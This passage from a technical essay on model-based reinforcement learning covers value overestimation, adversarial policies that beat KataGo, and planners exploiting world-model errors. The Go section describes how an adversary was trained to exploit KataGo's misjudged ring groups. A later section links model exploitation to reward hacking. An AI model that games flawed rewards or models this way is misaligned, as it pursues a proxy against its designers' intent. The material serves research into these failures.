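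More direct evidence came from a toy world in which an agent moves around a plane. Each action is added to the agent's position, and the planner knows this rule exactly. The task lasts 30 steps, but rollouts last only 10 and start inside a small square. Returns improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to head for places it had never tried, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward. The agent learned the task when Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

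No one has those correct values in practice. RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, instead trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

Qₙ(s,a) ← r + γ × (minimum over i of Qᵢ(s′,π(s′)))

In states where the networks have trained, their estimates are similar, so taking the minimum changes little. Their estimates differ more at edge-of-reach states, so the minimum is low, which discourages the policy from going there. An extra training term keeps the networks from becoming too similar. In the toy world, the estimates differed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the version with the correct values.

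With exact dynamics, RAVL scored above 76 on all nine datasets in the table, although Sims and colleagues retuned one of its settings for this test. With learned models, it averages 77.3 on the full set of twelve datasets, slightly behind MOBILE at 80.0. Its advantage is therefore that it keeps working as models improve. Sims and colleagues also note that models for these benchmarks are already very accurate. In a task with less accurate models, a planner may need protection against both problems.

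### Rollouts that stop where the model is uncertain

The other way to limit the damage from untrained values is to rely on them less. A rollout of H steps in effect gives its starting state the target

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴ × (estimated value of the final state)

At γ = 0.99, a rollout of H steps gives its final value estimate a weight of γᴴ, which is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.13 for 200. If that estimate is 1,000 too high, the target is 951 too high after 5 steps and 134 too high after 200.

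But longer rollouts base more of the target on rewards along a path that the model may have got wrong. If each predicted reward is 0.05 too high, this adds about 0.25 to the target over 5 steps and 4.3 over 200. Long rollouts therefore help when the final estimates are much worse than the model.

Ni and colleagues build on this in an algorithm called NEUBAY. They extend Sims and colleagues' analysis to show that the error in the value estimate at the start of a rollout is at most the discounted sum of the fitting errors along the way plus γᴴ times the error at its end. This error is measured against the policy's value in the model, so the bound doesn't include the model's own error.

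NEUBAY trains 100 models and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. Each rollout uses a single model and continues until the disagreement exceeds its maximum in the recorded data or the episode ends. The models also rescale their internal features at every step, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. On one HalfCheetah dataset, predicted states blew up after about 10 steps without this rescaling but stayed bounded with it.

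Most of the tasks have episodes of 1,000 steps. In 21 of 23 such tasks, the 75th-percentile rollout lasted between 64 and 512 steps. Ni and colleagues then lowered the level of disagreement at which rollouts stopped. As this threshold fell from the maximum in the data to the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles, the average score on D4RL's twelve locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 69.6, 45.1 and 22.5. In the runs that collapsed, the estimated values were far above what the policies achieved, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts.

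This does not necessarily contradict the finding that 200-step rollouts hurt MBPO on Hopper, because MBPO used a fixed length, while NEUBAY continues a rollout only while its models' predictions agree. MBPO also had less to gain from longer rollouts, because its agent could correct overestimated values by acting in the real environment.

NEUBAY has no penalty for uncertainty. It trains an agent with memory to do well on average over the 100 models, so that the agent can work out during the real task which one is closest to the truth. Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the two slot-machine arms mentioned earlier. The logged arm pays out half the time, the other is unknown, and the agent has 100 pulls. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls the logged arm. Without one, it tries the unknown arm for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. This loses a little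 if the unknown arm is worse but gains a lot if it is much better.

In stay-or-jump, unlike with a slot machine, the agent can't go back after a bad choice, because a failed jump leaves it in the pit forever. The stopping rule doesn't help there either. If the log contains only stays, the models' predictions should differ more for the jump than for anything recorded, so the rollout would end right after the jump and the values of G and the pit would again go untrained. More generally, long rollouts push the untrained values further into the future only where the model has enough data for the rollout to continue.

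The benchmark results fit this. NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, but it was behind the best competing method on every group of tasks:

| Group of tasks | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (narrower data) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (maze navigation) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last two rows compare it only with other model-based methods. Among medium-quality datasets, it was one of the best methods on 5 of 7 with moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On Hopper medium it scored 54.2, while the best method scored 110.8. Adding a small uncertainty penalty raised its score to 105.8, but in AntMaze penalties made its results worse. Ni and colleagues attribute the weak AntMaze results to narrow data, contact-heavy movements that are hard to model, and rewards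 too rare to guide exploration.

They also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. This is standard on these benchmarks, but a truly offline agent couldn't do it. ADM-v2, a method from the same year, uses longer rollouts, up to the full 1,000 steps. It combines them with an uncertainty penalty, and when the penalty is weak, very long rollouts can lower its scores.

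### Exact rules and a learned value function in Go

A Go program can have exact rules and an exact reward, because it can compute which moves are legal and who has won. But Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, so no program can compute all their values. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Its tree search uses the suggestions to decide which continuations to explore and the estimates to evaluate the positions where it stops. A line of search therefore usually ends in a learned value, as a short rollout does.

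Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. Their first adversary tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early and losing on points. They blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new adversary. The new one let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured all of it. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

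| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

A visit is one pass of the search down its tree, and 4,096 visits already make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The last two rates come from 50 games each. More search helps, but KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

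The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, because KataGo's network evaluates ring-shaped groups incorrectly. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the group. The weakness is consistent enough that one member of the research team, a strong Go player, learned to exploit it by studying the adversary's games. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

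KataGo's planning model was partly wrong in these games, because its search assumes that the opponent plays as KataGo would. But Go is a game of perfect information in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so a program with the correct value of every position could keep a winning position against any opponent without predicting the opponent's moves. The failure therefore comes from the learned network. KataGo trained almost entirely on games against itself, in which such rings presumably mattered too rarely for it to learn their value.

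Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried two other defences. In one, an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

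| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| The same network, different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack that involves no ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The adversary in the second row won less often against deeper search, taking 27% of games at 65,536 visits according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo's training later included positions from both attacks, but the May 2024 network still lost most games to another ring attack.

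The defences did make attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Yet KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. The successful attacks differed from the earlier ones mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which matter little to a human defender.

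None of the defences in the paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, withstood a newly trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work, because learning to resist any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so they recommend looking for faster ways to generate attacks. They also suggest training methods that use many different opponents, and programs that keep learning while under attack.

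## How planners seek out model errors

Beating KataGo took an adversary trained to find its mistakes. A planner can select for mistakes in its own model without an adversary, because it picks the option with the highest estimated value out of many. An option can rank highest because it is good or because the model overrates it, and it is impossible to tell which from the estimates alone.

### Choosing the largest estimate

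Suppose an agent has 100 actions that are all worth 5, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of them tends to be too high. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) puts the expected gap between the largest and smallest of 100 such errors at 5.015. By symmetry, the largest error averages half of that, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate expects about 7.5 from an action worth 5. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 actions and about 4.9 with a million. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse.

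The overestimate is harmless in this example because every action is equally good, but it does harm when the agent knows some actions better than others. Suppose the agent knows exactly that one of the 100 actions is worth 6, while the other 99 are still worth 5 and their estimates still have random errors. At least one of those 99 estimates will almost certainly exceed 6, so the agent will nearly always choose an action worth 5 over the one worth 6. Even if the known action were worth 7, the agent would choose it only about one time in ten.

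The same happens in stay-or-jump if S offers several jumps, each with a true p of 0.1 and none in the log. Suppose the model's estimate of each p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With one jump, there is a 44% chance that the estimate exceeds the threshold of 5/9 and the agent jumps. With five jumps, there is a 95% chance that at least one estimate exceeds the threshold. The model is no worse at predicting any single jump, but the agent has more chances to find one whose p the model overestimates.

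The highest estimate can be too high even if the errors are neither random nor independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers m actions with equal true values and estimates whose errors add up to zero. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). For 100 actions and C = 1, this minimum is only about 0.1, but it is reached only in the unusual case where 99 estimates are about 0.1 too high and one is almost 10 too low.

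They also produced the bias without noise. For each of ten actions with identical values, they fitted a polynomial to exact values at a few states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials matched every sample exactly but overestimated more, because they were less accurate at the states left out.

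Bootstrapping spreads the bias, since the maximum for one state becomes part of the target for another. If every state had 100 equally good actions and each sweep added fresh standard-normal errors, the overestimate b would settle where b = 2.5 + 0.9b, which is 25, although no true value in this problem exceeds 10. The same overestimate in every state would leave the ranking of actions unchanged, but in practice the errors differ between states, so bootstrapping also spreads false information about which states are better. In the Atari games where van Hasselt and colleagues found the most extreme overestimates, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began.

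Their remedy, Double Q-learning, picks the action with one set of estimates and values it with another. If the two sets have independent errors, the second estimate of the chosen action is right on average. Double DQN, the version for large neural networks, takes the second estimate from the target network, an older copy of the main network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial fix. Double Q-learning also can't remove an error that both sets share. For example, two value functions trained in the same wrong model of stay-or-jump would both give jumping a value of 8.1.

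### Hallucinated values in Dyna-style planning

An overestimate is especially persistent at a state that doesn't exist, because no real experience can correct it. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) study Dyna agents whose models predict such states. The value an agent assigns to an unreachable state depends on how the programmer initialised the value function and how that function generalises. They call this a hallucinated value, and use the same term for the values of states that the agent visits too rarely to learn them. They hypothesise that planning does harm when it moves the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones.

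Aminmansour and colleagues' main test is BorderWorld, a 42-by-42 grid with a goal in the centre and a border of squares that the agent can't enter. A neural network that has learned that moving west lowers the x-coordinate by 1 would probably apply that rule at the edge too, and predict that the agent enters the border. They built this flaw into an otherwise perfect model and started every value at 1, the reward for reaching the goal. Planning then raised the values of real squares beside the border, and the agent headed for the border instead of the goal.

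They compared four planners, which run the model either forwards or backwards and use either one-step or multi-step targets. Only the backward multi-step planner always takes its targets from real states. It starts at a state the agent has visited and runs the model backwards to generate earlier states that could have led there. It then updates the value of each generated state, using the predicted rewards along the way and the value of the real state.

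In 250,000 steps of BorderWorld, the backward multi-step planner collected far more reward than the other three planners, which improved slightly and then stopped. A simpler planner that takes only one step backwards from each real state also collected far more than those three, which suggests that the gain came from real targets rather than multi-step updates.

The evidence from ordinary benchmarks is weaker. Aminmansour and colleagues trained models on 100,000 transitions from each of three simple tasks, Cartpole, Catcher and Puddleworld. The three planners that used imagined targets did worse than Q-learning without planning in Catcher and Puddleworld, but two of them did better than it in Cartpole. The one-step backward planner also did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, even though it used only real targets. Hallucinated values are hard to measure directly in these tasks, and the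 backward multi-step planner may have done better partly because it spread rewards to earlier states faster.

Updating the models during training didn't remove the problem. If a hallucinated value is too high, it draws the agent to that region, where the agent collects data that can correct the model. If the hallucinated value is too low, the agent avoids the region and never collects that data.

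Real targets also can't correct a wrong transition probability. In stay-or-jump, G and the pit are real states and the planner values them correctly, but the agent still jumps because the model is wrong about how often a jump leads to each.

### When a model reverses the ranking of policies

These examples raise the question of whether a model can be wrong without giving a planner anything to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation by comparing two policies. Let V^π be the value of policy π from the agent's starting state in reality, and V̂^π its value in the model. The model is exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

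V^π > V^π′ and V̂^π′ > V̂^π

Stay-or-jump is an example, since staying beats jumping by 5 to 0.9 in reality but loses by 5 to 8.1 in the model.

The main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open subset. This means that the set includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. The set of all policies, including randomised ones, is an example. The theorem makes two assumptions:

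- Neither the model nor reality is trivial, meaning that neither gives all the policies the same value.
- The two are not equivalent, meaning that they do not rank all the policies identically.

Under these assumptions, the model is always exploitable. The theorem shows that the two worlds must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This is stronger than showing that the rankings differ, since they could differ only in their ties, where π ranks higher than another policy in one world and the two are tied in the other.

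The proof compares gradients, which give the direction in which a change in the action probabilities raises a policy's value fastest:

1. A policy's value solves a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. It therefore changes smoothly and has a gradient at every policy that gives each action a positive probability.
2. If the gradients of V and V̂ point in different directions at some policy, some small change to that policy raises V and lowers V̂. One small step along that change and one small step the opposite way give two policies that the model and reality rank in opposite orders.
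3. The alternative is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. They must then do so for all policies, because the behaviour of a ratio of polynomials on a small region determines it everywhere. Any path that keeps V constant also keeps V̂ constant, and V̂ rises whenever V does. The two rankings are therefore identical, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

The theorem does not apply to some wrong models because they rank every policy correctly. If the true p in stay-or-jump were 0.6 and the learned one 0.9, the model would overvalue jumping by 2.7, but policies that jump with higher probability would have higher value under both values of p.

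Such agreement is fragile when the agent has more choices. Suppose S offers two jumps, A and B. The model has the correct success probability for A, 0.9, but has 0.8 for B when the true value is 0.7. In both the model and reality, A is the best choice, B is second and staying is third. A policy that chooses A with probability 1/11 at each step in S and otherwise stays is worth 6.55 in both. Always choosing B is worth 6.3 in reality and 7.2 in the model, so it is worse than the first policy in reality but better in the model.

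This reversal is harmless, because a planner that finds the best policy in the model chooses A, which is also best in reality. The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but the reversal may be tiny, and the pair may not include the policy the planner chooses. Limiting the planner to good policies doesn't rule out reversals, since the theorem also covers all policies within a fixed ε of the optimum. But if ε is measured in real value, any policy in that set is at most ε worse than the best one. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't formally apply to continuous motion.

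### The link to reward hacking

Reward hacking has a matching definition, with two reward functions in place of the two transition models. For any reversal that a wrong model causes, some wrong reward causes the same reversal. The proof constructs that reward by taking, for each state and action, the discounted number of visits that the model's preferred policy makes in reality and subtracting the number that the truly better policy makes. Under this reward, the preferred policy's return is higher by the sum of the squared differences.

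In stay-or-jump, a jump leads on average to 0.9 discounted visits to G and 8.1 to the pit, while staying forever gives 10 discounted visits to S. The constructed reward is therefore +1 for jumping, −10 for each stay, +0.9 in G and +8.1 in the pit. Under this reward, jumping is worth about 67 and staying −100. This reward only has to reverse a single comparison, whereas the altered reward r̃ derived earlier reproduces the model's optimal values.

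The converse fails, because a wrong reward can cause ranking errors that no wrong transition model can. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing a red button and 0 for pressing a blue one in every state, and a wrong reward swaps these values. The wrong reward reverses the ranking of "always red" and "always blue". A wrong transition model cannot reverse it, because neither policy's value depends on which states follow.

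The two problems also differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. For any such list, apart from degenerate cases, there is a reward that differs meaningfully from the true one but never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two policies on the list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no similar guarantee holds for transition models, and leaves open what conditions would provide one.

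### A safe horizon

Since tiny reversals matter little, the same work also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if reality prefers one policy by more than ε while the model prefers the other by more than ε. Each policy's value differs between the two worlds by at most the tight simulation bound, so two such gaps can't occur together if that bound is at most ε. Solving for the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), gives the longest one at which this guarantee holds:

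H = { 1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ) } / 2

Here δ is again the largest share of probability that the model misplaces at any state and action, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.909.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (stay-or-jump) | 2.1 |
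| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

For small errors, a horizon ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The formula is tight, and a two-state example attains it. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives none and can't be left. In the rewarding state, one action keeps the agent there and the other leads out with probability δ, but the model has the two actions swapped. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, in both the real environment and the model, always taking the action that is safe there is worth 49.75 more than always taking the other.

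A planner within the safe horizon can still lose more than ε, because the definition of exploitation requires a large gap in both the model and the real world. The earlier two-room example, where γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, is within the safe horizon for a tolerance of 49.75. The worthless room's value is only about 0.5 higher than the other room's in the model, so the reversal doesn't count as exploitation at that tolerance, but the planner still loses 98, almost twice the tolerance.

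Three recent experiments measured how easily a practical search finds errors in neural models, which neither the theorem nor the horizon formula shows.

### Following gradients through a neural model

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of planning with DINO-WM, a world model that, like LeWorldModel, is used to plan towards a goal image. Both methods try to reduce the distance between the predicted image vectors and those of the goal image. Gradient-based planning starts from a random action sequence and repeatedly adjusts all its actions in the direction that lowers the predicted distance. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples many sequences, keeps those with the smallest predicted distances and samples again near them.

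They then ran the planned actions in a simulator to see how close each plan really came to the goal. On 50 new trajectories in PointMaze, a navigation task, gradient-based planning steadily lowered the predicted distance without lowering the real one. CEM lowered both, and the two stayed nearly equal.

Agrawal and colleagues proposed two explanations and tested a remedy for each. Gradient steps may lead to actions and states unlike anything in the training data, where the model's errors accumulate. Alternatively, the predicted cost may be so uneven, with many poor local minima, that its gradients are unreliable even near the data.

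For the first, they ran the gradient-based planner, executed its actions in the simulator and trained the model further on what happened. For the second, they used adversarial training, which makes the small changes to recorded actions and state vectors that most increase the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the recorded outcome despite those changes. This method needs no simulator. The table shows success rates in percent.

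| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on planner-made trajectories | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block) | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall (navigation) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher (arm control) | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Training on the planner's own trajectories helped only in PointMaze, and it didn't close the gap between predicted and real distance. Adversarial training narrowed the gap and smoothed the predicted cost. It also let the gradient-based planner match or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data isn't necessarily the cause of the gap and that more data alone won't make gradient-based planning work.

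That conclusion applies to the data they added. Each retraining also changes the model, so the next gradient search may find new errors that the latest data don't cover. Adversarial training also depends on an assumption, because it trains the model to predict the same outcome for slightly different actions. This is reasonable for small changes to a push, but performance fell when the changes were too large. Adversarial training also provides no information about actions unlike any in the data.

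### Judging plans and optimising them

A model that misleads a gradient search may still be useful for choosing between plans. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single frozen model of AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The upper two of the model's three levels set subgoals, and the lowest chooses the robot's movements. The standard planner, H-JEPA, takes up to 90 gradient steps at each level.

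Liu and colleagues ran the planned actions in the simulator from 720 saved states, after different numbers of gradient steps. The real distance to the subgoal, measured between image vectors, was 25.3 before any steps, 23.0 after 10, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling. The difference between the real and predicted distances, which they call optimism, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7.

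The predicted cost equals the true cost minus the model's optimism, which is the amount by which the model underestimates the cost. A gradient step that lowers the predicted cost can therefore lower the true cost, raise the optimism, or both. If a model is too optimistic by the same amount about every plan on a list, it still ranks them correctly. A gradient search also depends on how the optimism changes with the actions, and even a small error can change steeply.

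To compare the two uses directly, they took 300 saved states and gave the model eight plans per state from each of three sources: the best plans from separate gradient searches, recorded action sequences that had started from similar states, and plans from a proposal network that had learned from recordings which actions lead from one state to another. The simulator then ran each plan from the same saved state the model had used.

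| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation between predicted and real distance | Model picks the best plan (chance: 12.5%) | Real distance after the chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The same model ranked recorded and proposed plans usefully but ranked plans found by gradient search no better than chance. Some of that difference could arise because the plans found by search resemble one another, which would make them harder to rank, but that wouldn't explain why the model's predictions were about ten times as optimistic for them. The recorded plans led to the worst outcomes, even though the model ranked them most accurately, because the robot was pursuing other goals when they were recorded.

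CriticJEPA, the resulting planner, uses the proposal networks to suggest plans at every level and the frozen model to pick one. A variant first improves each plan with five gradient steps, penalizing moves far from the original proposal. The table gives results over three separately trained models and 450 episodes per method, with computation in trillions of operations per episode.

| Planner | Success in AntMaze | Computation |
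|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA, up to 90 gradient steps | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no check by the model | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Model picks from many proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Five gradient steps, then model picks | 89.1% | 5.11 |

A little optimisation improved planning, but more did not improve it further. On one of the models, two gradient steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%, while twenty steps gave 90.7%. Giving H-JEPA five times as many starting points at the lowest level barely changed its success rate, which was 70% compared with 72%. When H-JEPA failed on tasks it solved in other runs, its top-level subgoals lay inside walls 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% when it succeeded.

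The model's rankings mattered less in other tasks. When a robot arm moved cubes, a single unchecked proposal succeeded in every episode, while H-JEPA succeeded in about half. The improvement there came entirely from the proposal network. A network trained on recordings also tends to propose actions like those recorded, so the good rankings don't show that the model can accurately rank actions missing from the data.

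### Comparing more candidates

A planner that only compares plans can still choose badly if it compares many that the data barely cover. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, separately varied the number of candidates and the coverage of the data. In their main test, a simulated robot pushes a named block towards a target on a table. A world model with 28 million parameters generates a video of the result for each candidate push, and the planner scores the videos. They measured regret on a scale where the best available push scores 0 and a random one averages 1.

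The policy that collected the data usually made a default push. It chose other actions in 25% of the recorded clips for high coverage, 5% for partial coverage and 0.5% for low coverage. Kim and colleagues compared a standard model with one trained with more weight on rarely recorded actions, then trained further on the actions its own planner favoured.

At partial coverage, raising the number of candidates from 16 to 128 lowered the reweighted model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18 and the standard model's from 0.45 to 0.30. At low coverage, the extra candidates didn't help, and the standard model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. At high coverage, all the methods did well.

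With more candidates, a planner has more good actions to choose from but also more overrated ones. At low coverage, adding candidates no longer helped, though it hardly made the results worse. One reason may be that the main planner favours actions that are common in the data, which limits how far a false prediction can mislead it. A planner without that preference might have done worse as the number of candidates grew.

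Averaging over more videos of each action showed a similar pattern. Going from 1 to 16 videos per action lowered the reweighted model's regret from 0.17 to 0.12 at partial coverage but left it above 0.68 at low coverage. Averaging reduces random variation between videos, but not an error that they all share.

Better image quality did not mean a decision was more trustworthy. Kim and colleagues found that the 22% of decisions whose videos scored best on a standard measure of how closely images match the real ones had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. A score that combined the model's estimated error with how well the data covered the action worked much better. The 22% of decisions that passed it had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others.

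## Which model errors change decisions

Kim and colleagues found that realistic videos can lead to poor decisions. A model can also be wrong about much of the world and still lead to good ones. If a robot has to push a block, errors in its model about the shadows on the table don't affect how well it does. The simulation bounds count all misplaced probability, whether or not it affects a decision, so they may be far too pessimistic for a model whose errors concern only such details.

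### Value equivalence

When a planner applies a Bellman update, it uses the transition model only to compute expected next values. Two models that give the same expected values are therefore interchangeable for that update. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a definition. Let Π be a set of policies and 𝒱 a set of functions that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent to the real environment for Π and 𝒱 if

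T̂^π V = T^π V for every π in Π and every V in 𝒱

Stay-or-jump shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose the true p is 0.1 and the model can be wrong only about the jump. In the model, a jump leaves the agent in S with probability x, reaches G with probability y and otherwise ends in the pit. The optimal values V∗ are 5 in S, 10 in G and 0 in the pit. The true probabilities are x = 0 and y = 0.1, so the expected optimal value after a real jump is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Under a policy that always jumps, the value of S is 0.9 instead of 5.

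| Policies in Π | Functions in 𝒱 | Condition on the jump | Models that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | V∗ | None | Any x and y |
| Always stay, always jump | V∗ | 5x + 10y = 1 | From x = 0, y = 0.1 to x = 0.2, y = 0 |
| Always stay, always jump | V∗ and the values of always jumping | Also 0.9x + 10y = 1 | Only x = 0, y = 0.1 |

Adding a policy rules out most of the models, and adding a function rules out all but the true one.

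The model with x = 0.2 and y = 0, which qualifies in the second row, misplaces a fifth of the probability, and a jump never reaches G in it. Yet planning with it gives exactly the right values and the right action, because the model's update T̂ leaves V∗ unchanged and has only one fixed point. For the same reason, any model that gives the correct update of V∗ for every state and action has V̂ = V∗. But the agent doesn't know V∗ in advance, so it can't simply train the model to meet this condition.

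The same model fails when the task changes. If staying gave a reward of 0.05 per step instead of 0.5, staying forever would be worth 0.5 and jumping 0.9. In the model a jump can't reach G, so the agent would stay and lose 0.4, even though it knows the new reward exactly. A model used for many tasks has less room for error. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves conditions on the goals and rewards under which an agent's action values are consistent with only one transition model.

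Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models can only shrink as the set of policies Π or the set of functions 𝒱 grows, and that only the true model remains once the sets include all policies and all functions. In practice, far fewer policies and functions are enough. Π needs only one policy per action, because the update for any other policy is a weighted average of the updates for those policies. A function that is a linear combination of others in 𝒱 adds no new condition. For a problem with 100 states and four actions, Grimm and colleagues' upper limit on the number of free parameters in the class starts at 40,000 and falls by 400 with each linearly independent function in 𝒱.

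This freedom is useful when a model is too small to represent everything. Maximum likelihood, the standard training method, picks the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable, so it can use capacity on details that don't affect values. Grimm and colleagues compared it with training for value equivalence on small tasks, using data from a random policy and models of limited capacity. Training for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was tightly limited.

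In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) remove the need to choose functions by requiring only that each policy in Π has the same values in the model as in reality. Many wrong models can meet this requirement even if Π contains every policy. In one model they found for a grid of four rooms, the agent often moved diagonally, which is impossible in the real grid, but the errors cancelled out and every policy kept its true value.

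If the values match for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. This guarantee can fail if Π omits even one policy. The model might undervalue the omitted policy when it is the only optimal one, or overvalue it when it is bad. The second error occurs in stay-or-jump, where the model with p = 0.9 gives exactly the right value for always staying, the only policy in the log, but overvalues jumping. Checking every deterministic policy is infeasible in most problems, since even 100 states and four actions allow about 10⁶⁰ of them.

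### Training a model on values

Value-aware model learning builds this idea into the training loss. For a value function V, it measures the model's error at a state and action as

| Σ over s′ of { P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) } V(s′) |

If V is V̂, this is the size of the extra term in the altered reward r̃, apart from the discount factor. The loss penalises a dynamics error to the extent that it acts like a reward error. In stay-or-jump, if V is V∗, the guess of 0.9 has an error of 8, and the model with x = 0.2 and y = 0 has an error of zero.

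Because V is unknown, the original method minimises the error for the worst value function that the planner could represent. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, notes that a model with a small enough likelihood error also has a small value-aware error, but a model with a small value-aware error can have a very large likelihood error. In an extreme case, if the planner could represent only constant functions, every model would have zero value-aware error. However, minimising a worst case over many functions is usually difficult.

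Farahmand's iterative version instead uses the functions that value iteration produces on the way to its fixed point. To compute the next table from the current one, V_k, the planner needs only the expected value of V_k after each action. The method therefore repeats three steps:

1. Collect transitions from the real environment.
2. Choose the model P̂ that minimises the average over the recorded transitions of { V_k(s′) − Σ over s″ of P̂(s″|s,a) V_k(s″) }².
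3. Apply one Bellman update with this model and fit the next value function to the result.

The model only has to give the correct next update, and the method then retrains it for the following one. In stay-or-jump with p = 0.1, value iteration from a table of zeros always gives G twice the value of S. The wrong model with x = 0.2 and y = 0 therefore gives the correct update in every sweep.

Farahmand proves a bound on the resulting policy's loss, averaged over a chosen distribution of starting states and actions:

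average loss ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² × { C × (largest fitting error + γ × largest model error) + a term that vanishes with more sweeps }

Both errors are root mean squares over the data. The model error includes error from the limits of the model class and estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate. C is a coverage coefficient that compares the data with the states and actions that any sequence of policies could reach. At γ = 0.9, with no fitting error and a model error of 0.01, the bound is about 1.6 if C is 1, its best value. If C is 10, the bound is 16, which exceeds the largest possible value.

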